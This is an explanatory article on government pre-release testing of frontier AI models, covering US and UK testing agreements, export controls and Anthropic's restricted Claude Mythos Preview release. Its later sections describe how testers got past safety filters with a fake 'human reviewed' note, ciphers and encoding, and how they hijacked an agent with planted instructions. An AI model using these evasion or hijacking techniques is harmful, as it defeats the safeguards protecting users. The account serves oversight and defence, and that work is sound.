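# Government access to frontier AI before release: who controls release dates, model weights and knowledge of capabilities

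## What there is to control, and how government testing began

Pre-release access means government testers use an AI model before its developer offers it to the public. It applies to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which only a few companies can train. The best-known testers work for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre started as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and changed its name again in 2026.

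In its early years, government testing was mostly measurement. During 2026, American officials also began to influence when some models came out and who got them first, though people disagree about how far this went. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July 2026 that the Trump administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies." ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Control over a model consists of several powers that different people can hold, so it is hard to judge between the two accounts without first separating those powers.

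### From training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, gives an unusually full chronology of the model. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. During training, the company saves copies of the model at various points. It also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests). At this stage only the developer can step in, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

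Then the developer's own staff start to use it. Anthropic was worried that Mythos Preview might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before giving staff access. Employees got an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the system card came out.

Those six weeks matter because models inside a company often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The models may change the company's code or start training runs. Governments cannot reliably find out which systems a company uses internally or what those systems can do. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the regulator sees the protocol before the trial starts. The 2025 primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* described governance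 of internal use as apparently "absent". California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly mention internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines how "extensively" a company must use a model before the duty applies, and neither requires the underlying test data.

Next, outside groups test the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several, including government organisations, to examine its abilities in areas such as cyberattack, weapons and escape from human control. Testers' findings at this stage can lead to changes in a model even if the testers have no power over its release. Anthropic says CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its filter against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped it strengthen the filter.

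After testing, a developer may offer the model to trusted partners, organisations that receive it before the public, usually to find and repair security flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to a number of organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. It decided against a general release. Anthropic then released its next large model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of partners. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a growing pattern of companies restricting releases on security grounds.

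After a public release, the developer usually still runs the model on computers it controls, so it can alter the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. A government can press it to do any of these things. The developer loses this control if it publishes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can then run and alter the model without the developer, and neither the developer nor a government can recall the copies.

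### Five things that different people can hold

The release date is the most visible of the five, although one model can have several. Mythos Preview had one date for employees, another for partners and none for the public. Anthropic says it made each of those choices itself.

Control over who uses a model is separate from control over the model itself. Quartz (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it restricted the model to partners the government had vetted. Officials therefore had a say over OpenAI's customers, although OpenAI owned and ran the model.

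Holding the weights is the most durable form of control. Meta gave it up for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. American, British and Singaporean testers examined the model together in October and November 2024, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses the US centre. The weights were already public by then, so nothing the testers found could have prevented the release.

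Capability knowledge is knowledge of what a model can do, including unpublished results. A government can have this knowledge when the public has none of it. In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the US centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on certain models, according to an Associated Press story that appears in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

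Another thing to control is product messaging, which is what a developer tells the public about a model's abilities and dangers. Anthropic's marketing described Mythos as able to find thousands of critical software flaws and as too dangerous for general release. Tom's Hardware judged in May 2026 that the model, as described, appeared to have prompted the administration's interest in reviewing models before release. Most people who read the description could not check it because they had no access to the model, so the company's wording had considerable influence.

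### What a government can use

The mildest instrument is a voluntary agreement, in which a developer promises to let officials test its models. The American testing agreements of August 2024 and their successors are voluntary, as is the framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the order as authorising no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

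*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published by Just Security, argues that large developers benefit from signing up to a voluntary scheme because they help write the rules, they gain legitimacy from the state, and smaller competitors find it harder to catch up. On this reading, such a scheme can shape a whole market. This is an argument about incentives, though, and the article concedes that the order might come to nothing.

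Governments can also influence AI companies as customers, though only those companies that want government contracts. A department can attach conditions to a contract or withdraw from it. A $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic collapsed in a dispute before the Mythos affair. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, was considering privacy and security standards for any company whose language models process government information, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

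Export law goes further, letting the Commerce Department restrict what an American company may supply to foreigners. In June 2026 the department used this power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners". Anthropic withdrew the models altogether, and the administration restored access only after weeks of negotiation. Although no legislature had debated a licensing regime, Axios described the controls as in effect creating one that might later extend to other developers.

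A statute could compel access openly. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, a bill before Congress, would let regulators request a developer's code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper found a gap in the bill, because enforcement would start only when a company releases a system externally, and officials would already have to know which company to ask. Without a new law, Just Security argued, the president could not impose mandatory approval of models without citing an existing statute, and courts would quickly stop him if he tried.

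The last option is an informal request, which needs no legal basis. The administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a report by The Information cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The memo was leaked, but OpenAI also said publicly that it was limiting new models in response to government requests, so there is little doubt that the request was made. It is harder to tell how much pressure the request put on OpenAI. It came about two weeks after the export order against Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, and refusing must have looked risky. But a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic pulled its models, which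 suggests that fear of the same treatment was at most part of the reason OpenAI agreed.

### The right to test and the right to block

A right to test lets officials learn what a model can do before the public gets it, while a right to block lets them stop the release. A government can have either one without the other. The British institute has tested models for years without a veto. Its director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that its tests "are not 'government safety certificates'" and that it never endorses a model as safe. The American export order was a block that rested on trade law, not on any right to test.

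In practice, a right to test can still put pressure on a release. Testing takes time, and an official who has seen an alarming result can use it to argue for a delay. When more companies agreed in May 2026 to share models with the US government, the Washington Examiner reported in *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* that officials were not blocking releases, but that their reviews could affect how and when models came out. In August, the Center for American Progress went further in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calling the administration's framework voluntary "in name only".

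Whether that is fair depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. If it can still release on schedule and lose nothing, the government has at most a weak right to test. If it can expect an export order or a lost contract, the test is in effect a permit. The clearest early example of developers withholding access comes from Britain in 2024, and it suggests that the government there had at most the weak right.

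### History: from the promises of 2023 to the joint tests of 2024

The events below are history. Both institutes have since changed their names, and newer models have long replaced the ones they tested.

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to protect unreleased weights, to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and to share information with governments on managing risks. They did not promise to let a government test a model, and they gave officials no say over release dates or customers.

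Governments gained a role in testing frontier AI at the summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, complained that until then "the only people testing the safety of new AI models" had been the companies developing them. He announced an agreement to test models before release and credited it to the decision by Britain and the United States to set up AI safety institutes. Pinsent Masons, in *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, listed nine companies and company units, ten countries and the European Union as parties. China signed the summit's statement on risks but is not on that list.

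The agreement did not settle how long tests would take or what would follow if the institute found a fault, and by early 2024 companies wanted answers to both questions, Digital Watch reported in *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. People close to the companies told the Financial Times that the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of a British test, according to China Daily. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, replied that companies had agreed to testing before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice".

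Accounts differ on how much access Britain got. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, wrote in May 2024 that it had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, a critical study from the same year, said that three of the four major developers had not provided the pre-release access Britain had requested. Both accounts can be true, since Britain may have tested one model early without getting early access to others. The Ada Lovelace Institute also doubted the quality of the access, arguing that a tester who doesn't know what is in a model's training data can hardly tell whether the model has dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw.

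Cooperation did improve. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that UK AISI had tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. By November, Ilott and Leung counted 16 models evaluated in the institute's first year, including some already on the market. The institute still had no statutory basis, though the government had announced plans to give it one.

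The first joint British and American test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. According to the institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), each ran its own tests in a limited period before release, covering biology, cyberattack, software development and the strength of the safeguards. Staff first tried the model on practice tasks and read the results by hand to find problems in the set-up that limited its performance. They fixed those problems before running the full set of tests. In many tests the model worked as an agent, which means that it proposed a command, software ran the command in a sealed environment, and the model received the result before proposing the next.

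For biology, the American testers used LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading data tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. US AISI and UK AISI said that such figures may understate what a model can do, because the testers had little time, they spent far less than a human would have cost, and users would probably find better techniques later. They also warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release".

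Anthropic saw the initial findings before it released the model. The report came out on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release, but Britain withheld its biology results from the public.

The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives an overview of the test. US AISI and UK AISI again opened their full report with a disclaimer, this time adding a passage on the limits of the results. OpenAI (2024) published its system card on the day of release, so readers could compare the developer's account of o1 with the two governments' account.

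## The US testing agreements: what developers hand over and what is published

The US AI Safety Institute took part in those joint tests under two memoranda it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release, and work with it to study how to measure and reduce dangers. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, in consultation with its British counterpart. TechRepublic noted that the memoranda are not legally binding.

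The agreements continued after the administration that made them left office. On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* mentions that CAISI had "renegotiated" its previous partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not say when this happened or which clauses changed. Officials talked about safe and trustworthy AI in 2024, but by 2026 their emphasis had shifted to national security and international competition.

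NIST has published summaries of the agreements but not their texts. The summaries leave out how long before release a developer must hand over a model, whether it may pick which models count as "major", whether testers receive the weights, how long they can keep what they receive, and who must approve publication. They also contain no promise by any developer to wait for testing to finish before release. On this subject, NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements", which implies that a developer may ignore what the testers find. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by Transformer, says that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. On the public evidence, the agreements give the government only a weak right to test.

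Within a week, the Commerce Department's page summarising the three new agreements had disappeared. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the page showed an error message instead. The text is available on NIST's own site. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer that the testing continued.

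### One evaluation, from access to repair

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of a single American test. It describes how, in July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a computer and on websites for its user.

OpenAI gave the CAISI team early access to ChatGPT Agent, which the team used to learn how the system was built. The team later attacked the released product, using the agent itself to help look for flaws. They found two fairly traditional software flaws, and at first they thought OpenAI's other protections made both useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would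 have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. The testers told OpenAI at once, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

This is a good result, but early access did not lead to a repair before release in this case. This kind of finding is also easier to act on, because a company has strong reasons to close a security hole in a popular product whether or not a government asks. If testers instead find that a model is very good at something dangerous, there may be no one-day fix, and the public agreements don't require the developer to look for a slower one.

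Anthropic gave testers deeper access when CAISI and UK AISI attacked the filters on its Claude models. It supplied versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against each added layer of protection. An unprotected version can also show whether a model is able to answer dangerous questions, which testers can't learn from a refusal. Anthropic handed over the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules, down to specific forbidden requests. Testers could also see the filter's scores for each exchange, so they could tell whether a failed attack had come close.

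Neither company mentions handing over weights, and a developer could supply everything on these lists while keeping the model on its own computers. But the 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which are normally cut off from the public internet, so a model would presumably have to run inside them. NIST does not name the sites or explain how a model gets there.

OpenAI says the centre's tests cover cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and other national security matters. The most detailed recent example of the scoring is NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, is not a party to the agreements, but the testers compared the model with leading American models, whose system-level safeguards they had switched off.

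One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software inside the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model is given a flaw and must build a working attack from it. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses, the final and most severe stage. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at cyberattacks a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

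The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a success shows only that a model could attack small, poorly protected systems once it was inside.

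The centre then combines results from many tests into one scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which comes from exam design. The method uses the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with an even chance at a task would, with 400 more points, have odds of 10 to 1 and solve it about 91% of the time. Kimi K3's place on the scale is less certain than the others' because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted limited the testers to a selection of their tests.

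Developers learn what the tests find, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, and so do officials elsewhere in government. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that gives regular feedback on the tests. Evaluators from across government may also take part in the testing. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA decides when to share the results of a separate, classified process. The public sees only what CAISI or the developer chooses to publish.

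### What the public got from more than 40 evaluations

NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced, unreleased models. At least five evaluations had led to a public report by then. Two were the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The other three covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in September 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, tested that November, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable from China at its release, though still behind the leading American ones.

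The published share may be smaller than five in 40. NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing what the agreements with American developers allow, so it may not include the reports on Chinese models.

The imbalance exists because anyone can download Kimi K2 Thinking, so the centre needs no permission to test it or publish the results. But it depends on American developers' goodwill for early access to their next models. The administration's AI Action Plan also told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models where appropriate.

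Most of what the public knows about tests of American models after 2024 therefore comes from the developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the centre's work had led to "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for the details.

According to Anthropic's post, testers found they could get past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic closed that gap. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and swapped characters, and Anthropic improved its detection. They built a "universal jailbreak", one method that works for many forbidden requests, by encoding the exchange so that the filter missed it. Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards. Later the testers automated the work with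 a system that starts from a weak jailbreak and improves it step by step.

Government staff found these faults and the repairs are real, but Anthropic credits CAISI and UK AISI together, so readers cannot tell how much CAISI contributed. Transformer found no CAISI contribution in later system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that UK AISI has been better at the work. That may be right, but system cards contain only what developers choose to publish, and findings from classified tests are unlikely to appear in them.

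### Money, leaders and the halt in publication

The centre does all this with very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By either count, the British institute has several times as much. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that the centre could use more resources because the people it needs can easily earn more at a private company. In June, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100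 million.

Its leadership has been less stable than its budget. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026 and left after four days. The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had asked him to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary that Fall had "resigned", but the same letter cited reports that the White House had ousted him too, so it is unclear whether he left voluntarily. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting director and still held the post in November.

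In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put the new executive order into effect, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources (the story also appears in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing and working with other agencies. Some officials suspected that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over the tests, and some were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI and talked to officials about preserving CAISI's powers.

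Members of Congress were raising the issue by June, earlier than the August date usually given for their questions. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In a narrower complaint on 13 August, Khanna wrote that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the Action Plan had told it to study both. He asked for the reasons by 1 September.

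The centre released some work after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press's November statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too sweeping. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out on 23 July, more than six weeks after the instruction, and NIST has also listed new guidance from the centre on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI. The instruction may have had exceptions, or officials may have relaxed it for a Chinese model and a British partner. The halt had little effect on what was published about American models, because the centre had published so little about them since 2024.

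CAISI published the guidance under another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. The center's official role hardly changed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government.

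A change in who supervises the staff would matter more than a change of name. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The story, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, cites a White House official who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said the secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would be around the time Burns left.

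In November, the Associated Press published *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, in which two former government officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. This story and the earlier one agree on the direction of the change, although their sources have different interests. The earlier source is a serving official who defends the change, while the former officials wanted to protect current staff. The stories do not establish how many people are affected or whether anyone has changed a finding.

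### Should the results be public?

The obvious argument for confidentiality is that some results are dangerous to publish. Criminals could have used the attack on ChatGPT Agent until OpenAI fixed the flaws, and a trick that gets past one developer's filter may work on another's. Some findings reveal problems that cannot be fixed, such as evidence about which steps in making a biological weapon a model can help with.

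This argument justifies delaying publication and cutting details, but it is a much weaker reason to publish nothing. The Kimi K3 assessment reported how far each model got without including a working attack. OpenAI described the flaws in its agent after fixing them, and the description seems of little use to an attacker.

A better reason for secrecy is that it encourages developers to be candid. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer that fears embarrassment can send the testers a weaker version of its model, fewer documents or nothing. Anthropic gave them a record of its own known weaknesses, and it is hard to imagine a company doing that if the record might appear in a government report. Nobody knows how much developers would hold back. Both companies chose to write about their tests in September 2025, so they don't seem to fear publicity itself. But they picked the examples, which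 were mostly faults they had already fixed. A developer would be very unlikely to blog about a finding that it disputed or considered too expensive to fix.

Budd argues that publishing lets other researchers build on the centre's work and helps businesses avoid unsafe models. He thinks the centre's reports already let businesses avoid DeepSeek's models. Outsiders also need to read how a government test worked to find its weaknesses. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake along the way.

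The new reporting lines make the centre's independence a more pressing concern. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. That may well happen, but the public would still need published results to check what the staff found. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of this weight "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". Private evaluation firms are a poor substitute, because developers can limit their access or stop using them.

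The US government also invites the suspicion that it is advertising for American companies when it publishes named results mainly for Chinese models and keeps those companies' results private. The Kimi K3 assessment may be accurate, but its text refers to the American models that did better only as a group, so readers cannot look up which one completed the simulated attack most often. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to a sensible compromise because it named the model but left out Britain's biology results.

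## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer withholds a model and chooses its users

Anthropic published a great deal about Claude Mythos Preview but let very few people use it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the 244-page system card of 7 April 2026 was the company's first for a model it was not offering commercially. A draft announcement had already leaked from a badly configured publishing system. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic warned in the draft of coming models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

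Anthropic could have released the model generally but had not scheduled a release, so "withheld" is a little misleading. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities, said the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Feedback from internal testers and a small outside group persuaded Anthropic to launch the model only to selected organisations.

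### The partners and their terms

The programme for those organisations is called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

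Partners could use the model only for defence. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. They could also scan open-source software. Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic later let them share findings with regulators, software maintainers and the press, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*.

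Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced (a token is a word or a piece of one). They could use the model through Anthropic's own service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they never needed a copy of the weights.

On 2 June Anthropic announced access for about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. It chose partners mainly on whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been scarce in the first group. Every new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting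 access.

### Anthropic's evidence of danger

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is a working way to use that flaw in an attack. Anthropic was more worried about exploits than vulnerabilities. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the main reasons for the restricted launch.

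*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post by Anthropic staff (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), contains the technical evidence. The researchers placed a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration attack. The researchers ran many copies of the model at once on different files, starting with the files it had ranked most likely to contain flaws. A final copy filtered out trivial findings.

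The oldest flaw they found this way was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could send OpenBSD a number so far outside the expected range that its arithmetic overflowed. The system would then treat the number as both below one limit and above another, which should be impossible. It would delete the only entry in a list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. The thousand runs that produced this flaw and several dozen other findings cost less than $20,000 in total.

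Carlini and colleagues also tested how often the model could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced two in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

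Outsiders could check very little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of documents, for some of the secret findings. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April and didn't invent the finding later, but the hash can't show how serious a flaw is.

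### The British tests

UK AISI supplied the first detailed government evidence on Mythos Preview. It tested the model on "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

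In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer version also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The earlier version had failed to complete it, so a real improvement is more likely.

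Partners seem to have been using the newer version since 7 April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If so, the first British result understated the capabilities of the model Anthropic had given to about 50 organisations, and the public didn't learn this until May. If a developer keeps improving a model after a government tests it early, the developer's customers can have a more capable version than the one the government tested.

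A simulated range shows whether a model can carry out a long attack without a human choosing each step. This is more informative than separate puzzles, because a real attacker has to move from machine to machine, using what it learned on one to get into the next. But the testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so the result is no evidence that it would attack unprompted or could break into the network from outside. The networks were also undefended, as in the Kimi K3 test, so UK AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

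The range may also understate what the model can do, because UK AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and performance was still improving at that limit. In April the model failed on Cooling Tower, a network that simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that came first, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

### Was the warning an advertisement?

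A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that the product is very powerful. In *Mythos or mirage*, an article on Airbus Protect's site, Jowers (2026) told security teams to "look past the marketing". Airbus Protect is not a neutral critic, since it works in security, but Anthropic plainly had something to gain. Partners would eventually pay for the model, and within weeks Anthropic was offering its business customers a trial version of a security scanner built on its public models.

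Anthropic's presentation of the model in April was flattering in places. Its announcement gave three examples of the model's discoveries, including a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The technical post adds that the flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit, but the announcement does not mention this.

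Sceptics also had evidence from outside the company. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the tools they had used before. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and no cyber catastrophe had followed.

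Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed this dispute in June. It combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three. Epoch AI thinks the two models had looked equal partly because some people compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because the older tests were too easy to show a difference.

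The case is weaker for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits also paid for much more searching during this time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages here were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

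Flaws that other people have confirmed are harder to dismiss as marketing. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had found in open-source software and rated high or critical. Anthropic's first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. That is a good record, but less impressive than April's, when reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the larger sample suggests that the model often overrates the severity of what it finds.

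The charge of pure marketing is therefore wrong, because Anthropic had good reason to worry about exploits, even though the worry was also good publicity. It is more reasonable to accuse Anthropic of exaggerating how much better the model was at finding flaws.

### Repairing flaws before attackers find them

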